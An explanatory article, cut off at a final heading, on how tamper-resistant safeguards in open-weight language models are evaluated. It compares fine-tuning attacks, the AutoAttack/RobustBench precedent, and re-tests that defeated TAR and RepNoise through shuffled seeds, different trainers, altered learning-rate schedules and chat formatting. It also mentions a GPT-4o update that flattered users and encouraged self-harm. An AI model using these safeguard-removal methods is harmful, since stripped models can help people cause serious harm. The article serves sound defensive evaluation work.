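# Standard attack suites and public leaderboards for testing tamper-resistant open-weight language models

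## Weight tampering and why its defenses are hard to compare

A large language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of writing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weight tampering means changing a released model's weights, usually by further training, so that its safeguards weaken. For example, a model that used to refuse requests for help with a crime may start to comply, or a model that lacked some dangerous knowledge may acquire it. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives tampering that leaves the model useful.

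Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses meant to resist tampering. Each has been tested mostly by its own developers, with attacks and metrics they chose, so readers can rarely tell from the published results which defense is strongest. A possible remedy is a standard attack suite (a fixed, published set of attacks run against every defense) with a public leaderboard of the results.

### Why open weights change the problem

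Developers who keep a model's weights on their own servers can prevent misuse after release by screening requests and answers with separate filtering programs, closing suspicious accounts, and withdrawing a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, because it cannot remove the copies already on other people's machines. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

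Many people remove safeguards. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that Hugging Face had about 7,000 models explicitly tuned to lack safeguards.

The usual tool for weight tampering is fine-tuning, the continued training of a finished model on a smaller collection of examples. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, often a few dozen, measures how far the model's output is from the desired text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, and a tamperer uses the same procedure with different examples. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which someone adapts a model for an innocent purpose and weakens its refusals as a side effect. Other methods, such as pruning (deleting some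 of the parameters) or merging two models, alter weights without training, but most research on tamper resistance deals with fine-tuning.

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Hossain and colleagues count LoRA among the techniques that have made tampering steadily more accessible.

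### Safeguards inside the weights

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) classifies safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the model's deployment. Content filters and access restrictions both need an operator between the user and the model. Open release removes that operator, leaving only whatever protection the developer has trained into the weights.

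Trained refusal is the most common safeguard. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge of the subject in place, which may be why refusal is so easy to undo. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples removed GPT-3.5's refusals.

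Unlearning aims to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on a "forget set" of hazardous material while keeping its performance on a "retain set" of everything else. Ordinary unlearning has proved nearly as fragile as refusal, and several teams have tried to make one or the other more durable. Two of their methods come up repeatedly in the debate about testing. RepNoise (representation noising) trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material look like random noise at every layer. TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the parameters so that the safeguard survives them.

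A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the model by filtering the pretraining data, the text on which the model first learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses in the comparison, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use hazardous information that a user supplied in the prompt. Casper and colleagues also read the evidence as suggesting that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply.

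### What the tests measure

Testers need separate scores for how harmful a tampered model is and how much general ability it has left. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly below.

StrongREJECT measures a model's harmfulness by its answers to harmful requests. An automatic grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures a model's knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind, not the hazardous knowledge itself.

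MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning. Without such a measure, the other scores would mean little. As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could obtain strong tamper resistance by overwriting the model with noise, but the model would be useless. An attacker likewise gains little from a model that agrees to everything but can no longer answer competently.

StrongREJECT scores cannot be converted into WMDP scores, or vice versa. Dombrowski and colleagues note that WMDP questions are innocuous enough that models rarely refuse them. A model can therefore score well on WMDP and still refuse every dangerous request, while a model that complies with everything may give convincing answers that are wrong. To estimate how much real help a model could give, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply its compliance rate by its WMDP accuracy. Most papers on defenses report only one of these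 two measures, depending on whether the defense works by refusal or by unlearning.

### Why a failed attack proves little

If a tester runs ten attacks on a defended model and all ten fail, the tester has learned only that those attacks fail at the settings tried. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses against inputs designed to fool machine learning systems. To meet that goal, a defender has to show that no attack works, which a list of failed attempts cannot do.

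The point is easy to put in symbols. Let A be the set of all attacks within the attacker's means, S the smaller set that the tester actually ran, and H(a) the harmfulness of the model after attack a. Because S is part of A,

max H(a) over S ≤ max H(a) over A.

The harmfulness that a tester measures is thus a lower bound on the worst case, so the measured resistance is an upper bound on the true resistance, and better attacks can only lower the measured value.

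An experiment by Che and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. They applied eight unlearning methods to the same Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters and ran eleven attacks on the results. With one method, representation rerouting, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Five of the attacks changed only the model's input, and they raised accuracy to 28% at most. A tester who ran only those five would have reported almost perfect unlearning. The other six changed the model's weights or internal activations, and the best of them raised accuracy to 66%. The team also found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

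Testers can also miss a whole class of attack. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined two defenses built to withstand fine-tuning, including TAR. They found that simpler attacks without fine-tuning could raise the rate of harmful answers from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

A good deal therefore depends on how hard the tester tried, and researchers distinguish between fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed attack is chosen in advance and applied to every defense alike, while an adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires that the attacker build an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defense, and it allows the attacker to take any later revisions into account.

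Carlini and colleagues consider tests that use only fixed attacks to be of very limited use. Researchers developed existing attacks and chose their default settings against earlier defenses, so an attack may fail on a new defense merely because nobody has adapted it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses whose inventors had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is a problem for leaderboards, which have to run their attacks more or less automatically.

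A defense's inventors are not in the best position to supply the missing attacks either. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 attacks on TAR and added some of them after finding that they broke intermediate versions. This is a sensible way to build a defense, but because the team improved TAR with those attacks in mind, its success against them is weaker evidence than success against an attack the team had never seen.

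### Claims that do not line up

Even if every team tested its own defense thoroughly, the results would be hard to put side by side. Hossain and colleagues compared how four teams had evaluated their defenses. Besides TAR, these were:

- Vaccine, which trains a model to keep its internal representations stable under small disturbances;
- representation rerouting (RR), which pushes the model's internal activity on harmful material away from its usual course;
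- latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's internal activity during training so as to provoke bad behavior and trains against it.

Of the three safety tests compared, the Vaccine paper used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and the LAT paper used StrongREJECT and a grader based on GPT-4. The TAR and RR papers used none of the three. No two of the four defenses therefore shared a score on any of these tests, and their measures of general ability also differed.

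Evaluations of RepNoise have reached conflicting conclusions about its robustness. Its inventors fine-tuned the defended model on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers and reported that it still refused more than 90% of the harmful questions in their test. Tamirisa and colleagues tried RepNoise under their own attacks and found that it lacked robustness. Both reports may well be accurate, since they describe different tests. Tamirisa and colleagues also have a rival method.

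Casper and colleagues write in a review that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other teams did the testing, the best result known to Casper and colleagues was resistance to only several hundred steps. But examples and steps are different units. With 32 examples in a batch, 10,000 examples amount to about 313 steps, so a claim of ten thousand examples and a finding of several hundred steps could describe the same defense. Hossain and colleagues cite the review but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports.

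Claims about TAR's resistance differ widely even when they are measured in the same unit. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) quotes an early version of the TAR paper as claiming resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a revised version claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues also re-tested TAR and RepNoise and found that small changes to the original tests defeated both. *Deep Ignorance* makes a much stronger claim of 10,000 steps, but that result also comes from the team that trained the models.

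In their review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They describe the field's evaluations as a patchwork that is hard to compare and trust, and they worry that without common tests, developers will be tempted to add superficial safeguards that happen to score well. Hossain and colleagues built the TamperBench toolkit to address the same problem.

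A shared suite would at least measure every defense in the same units and against the same attacks. But because the suite would be fixed, anyone training a defense could study it, and a good score would still be only an upper bound on the defense's resistance to tampering. It is unclear whether the bounds on a maintained leaderboard would be close enough to the true values to show which defenses are better, or would mainly show which ones handle the suite's particular attacks.

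## The precedent in image classification: AutoAttack and RobustBench

Research on image classifiers had the same problem some years earlier. Inventors tested their own defenses and reported high robustness, and other researchers then broke many of them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a standard suite, AutoAttack. Later that year, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on its entries. Together they are the closest precedent for a leaderboard of tamper resistance.

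### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class, although a person would still recognize what it shows. The attacker changes only the picture, not the classifier.

The perturbation budget defines what counts as a slight change to an image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and deer, the usual budget is 8/255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in all, and each value ranges from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every value, but none by more than 8, or about 3% of the range. Croce and colleagues took this limit from earlier researchers, who chose it so that the true class of the picture should stay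 the same.

In symbols, let x be a picture of class c, with its color values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let g_k(z) be the score that the classifier gives to class k for a picture z. Then z is an adversarial example for x if

|z_i − x_i| ≤ 8/255 for every color value i, and the class k with the highest g_k(z) is not c.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so testers run attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right. As with tamper resistance, the measured value is only an upper bound on the true one.

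### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack starts from projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack at the time. PGD computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the 3,072 numbers that most quickly increases a "loss", a measure of how wrong the classifier is. It moves the picture a short way in that direction, pulls any color value that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats:

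x_(n+1) = P(x_n + η · gradient of the loss at x_n),

where η is the step size and P is the pulling back.

PGD can fail even against weak defenses, and Croce and Hein gave two reasons, one of which was that its users kept the step size fixed. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to search widely and shrinks them when progress stalls. The first step is twice the size of the perturbation budget, enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size.

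The other habit was to use cross-entropy as the loss. Cross-entropy depends on the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and when that confidence is close to 100%, the gradient becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A defense can cause this by accident. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it pushes the confidence toward 100% and leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which for a correct class y is

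DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of class y. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out of the fraction. On one CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of 81.30%, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with a form of DLR reduced it to 41.16%.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD first with cross-entropy and then with a form of DLR that targets one wrong class at a time. It then runs FAB, which searches for the smallest change that moves a picture into another class and succeeds if that change fits the budget. Finally, it runs Square Attack, which makes random changes to the picture and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 tries. Square Attack is a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's output scores. The other three are white-box attacks, which also use the classifier's parameters to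 compute gradients.

On the leaderboard, each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. This saves time without changing the result, since an image counts against the model as soon as any attack succeeds on it.

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on every picture. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results as the percentage of test pictures that each model classified correctly. The first model comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial examples.

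| Defense | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Alternative training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
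| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The cross-entropy attack almost never fooled the model with the alternative loss, while DLR and FAB each fooled it on every image. FAB failed completely against k-winners-take-all. Accuracy under the combined attacks can be lower than under any single attack, as it was for adversarial interpolation, because different attacks succeed on different images.

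### Why it helped to have nothing to tune

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack parameter-free because a tester supplies only a classifier and a budget. They fixed its internal constants, such as the three-quarters threshold in Auto-PGD's test of progress, for all models and datasets.

Before AutoAttack, a tester had to choose the step size, the loss and the number of steps for each new defense, and a poor choice made the defense look stronger than it was. The tester had usually also invented the defense, and so had little reason to keep searching once the attacks failed. Guidelines such as those of Carlini and colleagues helped, but following them took skill, and Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow them could evaluate their defenses poorly.

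Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defenses. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the remaining model it was 0.03 points higher, but the reported figure had taken much more computation, with PGD started 180 times for each image. Croce and Hein's interest in showing that their attacks were strong matters little here, because anyone can check an adversarial example by giving it to the classifier. An attacker therefore cannot exaggerate success in the way that a defender can exaggerate robustness.

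Auto-PGD with DLR alone pushed accuracy below the reported figure for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Most of the corrections therefore required only one well-designed attack. The other attacks served mainly as a safeguard, because the DLR version was sometimes weaker than the best attack on a model, though always by less than 12 points. Croce and Hein recommended the suite as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

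### The rules of RobustBench

A fixed suite works only on defenses that suit its attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict the models that may enter:

- **The classifier must have gradients that are generally not zero.** Some defenses round off the input's color values, so that a tiny change in the picture has no effect on the output. Gradient attacks then get no direction, although adversarial examples may still exist.
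- **It must always give the same answer for the same picture.** Randomness makes gradients noisy and standard attacks much less effective. It also complicates the definition of robust accuracy, because a picture may survive one run and fail the next.
- **It must not run an optimization procedure each time it classifies a picture.** Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or expensive, so testers usually have to design an attack for the particular defense.

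Croce and colleagues argue that defenses of these kinds often obstruct the attacks without making the classifier much more robust. They acknowledge that the restrictions could discourage research on the excluded designs and promise to lift them when reliable standard tests become available. They accept this risk because they consider a trustworthy ranking of some defenses more useful than an unreliable ranking of all of them. The restrictions also limit what can be concluded from AutoAttack's success, which Croce and colleagues claim only for most of the models that satisfy them.

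An entry needs a public paper that describes the method, and the method's developers must give the maintainers a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack run, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it if they never receive the checkpoint.

The maintainers also accept results from other attacks, including adaptive ones. The leaderboard gives robust accuracy in two columns, one for the AutoAttack result and one for the "best known" value, which is the lowest that any evaluation has reached. Models are ranked by the best known value. In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 listed 98 models. The two columns were identical for 82 of them and differed by 0.13 points or less for another 11. This is some evidence that AutoAttack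 is usually close to the best that attackers can do, but the columns also agree when nobody has tried a stronger attack.

The remaining five models include two versions of MeanSparse, a method that adds a filtering operation to a finished robust model. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have put the modified model first if the maintainers had ranked by AutoAttack alone. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without MeanSparse. The same happened with a second model, where accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% under the modified attack.

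Croce and colleagues also promised to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack that needs no parameter tuning consistently outperforms it on a wide range of models with a similar amount of computation. Researchers have since proposed successors such as AutoAE, but AutoAttack was still the standard test in April 2026.

### A warning when the suite may be wrong

Croce and colleagues added a check on AutoAttack's reliability after a problem with the k-winners-take-all model in the table. This defense, invented by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes in the image can then abruptly switch signals on and off, which makes gradients unreliable for finding attacks.

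The inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack, which is black-box, had alone reduced it to 20.44%, much lower than any of the three white-box attacks did. A white-box attacker has more information than a black-box attacker, so it should do at least as well. When it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading it, and the true robustness may be lower still. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Even that may be too high, since according to a note beside the entry, an adaptive attack reduced a different model with the same defense to 0.16%.

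AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks (more than 20 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10). The maintainers flag such entries on the leaderboard as potentially unreliable, run additional adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same.

The warning is useful but misses some overestimates. The leaderboard flagged neither MeanSparse model, although AutoAttack had overestimated their robust accuracy by 2.18 and 3.14 points. The warning compares one part of the suite with another, so it cannot reveal a weakness that all four attacks miss.

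A similar check might work for weight tampering. Full fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that LoRA can reach, since W + BA is also a weight matrix. If LoRA breaks a defense and full fine-tuning does not, the tester has probably chosen poor settings for full fine-tuning, and the defense's score is less reliable.

### What earlier efforts got wrong

RobustBench was not the first attempt to compare image defenses. Croce and colleagues identify faults in several predecessors, two of which are relevant here.

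RobustML is a website that collects the claims made for defenses and outside evaluations of them. It has no standard attack for all defenses, so it depends entirely on volunteers, and Croce and colleagues found that volunteers contributed too seldom to keep it current. Tailoring an attack to a defense takes a lot of work, and few people will do it for every new defense. RobustBench still welcomes tailored attacks, but a model gets a score even if no volunteer evaluates it.

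DEEPSEC tested many combinations of attacks and defenses. Croce and colleagues, following a critique by Carlini, list several shortcomings, including that it reported the average result over several attacks instead of the worst. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and adding weak attacks to an average makes a defense look better. In the table above, adversarial interpolation looks clearly better when results are averaged over the four attacks. It classifies 53.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 46.7% for adversarial training. Under the combined attack the order reverses, with 36.45% for adversarial interpolation and 44.04% for adversarial training.

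### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench costs little to run. Croce and colleagues used free hosting for the website, a $2-a-month storage plan for the models, and graphics processors their research groups already had. Even so, activity has slowed. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the 8/255 budget grew from 63 models in 2021 to 98 in April 2026, but its newest entries come from papers published in 2024. As of September 2025, the project's code had last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

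Researchers still use RobustBench's results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), published in July, used all 186 models from four of its leaderboards for adversarial attacks to calculate how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures but does not show how well a classifier without a defense would do. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models averaged 87.49% on unaltered pictures, about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap exists because the best classifiers use newer designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank to 7.6 points. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the corresponding gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The matched comparisons are approximate because about half of them use a related design that had a published accuracy.

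VanillaBench thus measures the loss of accuracy that RobustBench's ranking leaves out. An entry can rise in that ranking by becoming more robust but less accurate, and a reader who looks only at the rank will not notice. For tamper resistance, the equivalent would be a defense that weakens the model before anyone attacks it.

Bunzel used the AutoAttack column throughout and so named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, although RobustBench ranks it second. People may keep using an old score after a corrected one is published, particularly when the two appear side by side.

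### What changes when the attacker changes the weights

A leaderboard for tamper resistance could copy much of this. Its maintainers could run the tests, report a worst-case score, include outside results and flag unreliable tests, although the attacks are harder to standardize.

Researchers have not agreed on a budget for weight tampering. On CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255 because a larger change might alter what the picture shows. Weight tampering can be measured in several ways, including training steps, examples and computing time, but none of these has an obvious threshold. Limiting how far the weights may move would not help much either, because people who have downloaded a model can change it as much as they like, as long as it remains useful to them. A limit on how much ability the model may lose is therefore closer to the purpose of the image budget.

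Attacks on weights also take more computation. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on four models, and a complete evaluation took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one graphics processor. The suite attacked thousands of pictures individually, but it never had to change the classifier. A tester of tamper resistance has to train a fresh copy of the model for each attack, then test it on a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary questions. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically, but fine-tuning has more settings, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of examples, and testers usually have to try several combinations. A suite of ten attacks, with ten combinations each and three repetitions of each combination, would require 300 training runs for every entry.

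The repetitions would be necessary because fine-tuning involves chance. AutoAttack also involves chance, but its results barely vary. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of the four models with four different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points. In fine-tuning, the seed usually determines the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's matrices, and each step builds on the ones before. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore produce models that behave differently.

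Finally, an attacker on images can make a separate change for each picture, whereas a tamperer produces one model and uses it for every prompt. This affects how a tester should combine the attacks. Let H(a, p) be the harmfulness of the answer to prompt p after attack a. Scoring in the manner of AutoAttack would take the worst attack for each prompt and then average over the prompts, while scoring whole models would average over the prompts first and then take the worst attack. The results satisfy

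average over p of [max over a of H(a, p)] ≥ max over a of [average over p of H(a, p)].

Suppose one tampered model gives fully harmful answers to half of the prompts and refuses the rest, and a second model does the reverse. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 0.5. The right side describes an attacker who keeps a single model. An attacker who keeps both could get closer to the left side by giving each prompt to both models and choosing the better answer, but would have to pay for two training runs and be able to tell which answer is better.

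## How small changes in a test overturn its result

Qi and colleagues, a team from Princeton and Google, re-tested TAR and RepNoise and defeated both defenses by making small changes to the original tests. Their result is the main evidence that developers' own tests of tamper resistance are unreliable.

Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because both teams of developers had stated clearly which attacks their defense should withstand and under what conditions it failed. They tested the checkpoints each team had released: a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters with RepNoise, and a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters from which TAR was supposed to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons. They used only fine-tuning attacks, since neither team claimed protection against other kinds of tampering, and they began with the developers' own code. They ran each attack five times with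 different seeds and consulted both teams to make sure they had reimplemented the methods correctly.

For RepNoise, the measure of harm was an automatic classifier that scores answers to BeaverTails questions from 0 (harmless) to 1. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the parameters. After these attacks, the model with RepNoise scored 0.08 to 0.13, while the same model without a defense scored 0.47 to 0.74. For TAR, the measure was accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions, where guessing gets 25% and the original Llama 3 model gets about 70%.

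### The order of the training examples

The RepNoise test code always presented the training examples in the same order and chose the model's most likely next token when generating an answer, so repeating the test always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with the code unchanged. They then shuffled the examples and changed nothing else. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models scored almost the same as an undefended model after the same attack.

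They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those figures lay within the range of the new runs, but the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack. This variation came from the training, since lucky guesses on the test cannot explain such a large difference. For a model that only guesses, the standard error on 1,273 questions is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273), or 1.2 percentage points, so the best of five guessing models would average about 26%.

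A tamperer can take advantage of this variation by running an attack several times and keeping the best model. If a single run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of working at least once in five runs. A tester who sees five failures has learned fairly little, because an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching an attack that works 20% of the time, a tester needs 14 runs.

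Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, intended to shuffle the examples but later found that a Hugging Face library had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one. As a result, every order of examples in their tests had already occurred in the attacks that TAR simulates during training, so they had accidentally trained the model against part of its own test.

### The training software

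Qi and colleagues next kept the attack settings but replaced the inventors' training programs with their own code, which used a standard Hugging Face trainer. The attacks on TAR generally became stronger and steadier, and the RepNoise model was then about as vulnerable as the undefended model.

An error in the original RepNoise code may explain part of this. Training programs usually add filler to the shorter texts in a batch so that all have the same length. The RepNoise code trained the model to predict this filler and the questions as well as the harmful answers, whereas the new code trained it only on the answers. Part of the original training therefore didn't help an attacker. Trying the attack on an undefended model first is sensible, but it would not have revealed the error, because the same code worked well on that model and raised its score to as much as 0.74.

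Some of the gap between the two programs may come from how the models generated their answers. The main text describes the trainer as the only difference, but according to the appendix, the new code also chose the words of each answer partly at random, while the old code always chose the most likely word.

Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the items in the RepNoise test set appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues had used to train the defense and to attack it. It is hard to say whether this helped the defense or the attack, since both used the same questions. Qi and colleagues kept the overlap in their main experiments to stay close to the original test.

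### The training settings and TAR's unstable start

A tester has to choose both a learning rate and a schedule for changing it during the run. Tamirisa and colleagues had varied both, along with several other settings. One of their attacks on TAR gave very uneven results and sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues changed only its learning-rate schedule, and the attack then succeeded consistently. The two versions used almost the same amount of computation, about 9 × 10^17 arithmetic operations.

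Qi and colleagues designed the new schedule after examining why some attacks on TAR failed. In the failed runs, the loss jumped in the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. They suspect the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer the questions. With the new schedule, the first updates were smaller and the loss declined smoothly toward zero. TAR's apparent resistance may therefore have depended on the attacker's training going wrong at the start. Anyone experienced in fine-tuning would probably notice a sudden rise in the loss and try to correct it.

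Tamirisa and colleagues had run into a similar problem while developing TAR. With their first training objective, the defense raised the attacker's loss for only a few steps, and then the loss stayed low. They switched to an objective that rewards the model for making nearly random predictions throughout the simulated attack. When they later attacked a finished TAR model, its predictions remained close to random for about the first 200 steps. This suggests that TAR can disrupt more than the first few steps, at least under the schedule they used. But this helps a developer little if an attacker can avoid the effect by choosing a different schedule.

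### The format of the question

Changing the prompt format raised TAR's score on the WMDP test without any tampering. In the standard test, the model receives each question as plain text, and the tester checks which of the letters A, B, C and D it rates as the most likely continuation. The first TAR checkpoint got about 25% right. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions into Llama 3's chat format, which marks the beginning and end of the user's message. The model now mostly answered in free text, often without starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o or human readers identify its choice from the full answer. Accuracy rose above 45%, so the model had evidently kept a good part of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove. Adding only the marker for the beginning of a text also improved accuracy significantly.

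Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to their retain set, which included a collection of instructions and answers containing a significant amount of the material they wanted the model to forget. TAR had therefore been teaching the model to retain some of this knowledge, probably in the collection's conversational form. They removed the material and trained a second checkpoint, whose accuracy no longer jumped when Qi and colleagues used the chat format. All the results on seeds, software and training settings above come from this second checkpoint, so the contaminated data did not cause them.

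### What else the defense changed

The second checkpoint often responded with nonsense to harmless questions about biology, such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions with the help of GPT-4o and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity, a score that is higher when the text is harder for another model (here GPT-2) to predict. They also ran a wider range of standard tests on both checkpoints.

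| Test | Llama 3 without TAR | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

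Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the general ability of these models with MMLU and described the loss as a modest trade-off, which is fair for MMLU alone. But MMLU only requires the model to pick a letter, so it can miss an inability to write coherent text. On the mathematics and programming tests, which require longer answers, the TAR model lost most of its ability. These figures are also relatively favorable to TAR, because Qi and colleagues ran each model on the standard tests with and without the beginning-of-text marker and reported the better result.

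TAR also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests in general. The training that removed biological knowledge may have weakened the refusals Llama 3 had learned earlier. A tester who used only WMDP would have recorded an improvement in safety.

### Knowledge that returned after unrelated training

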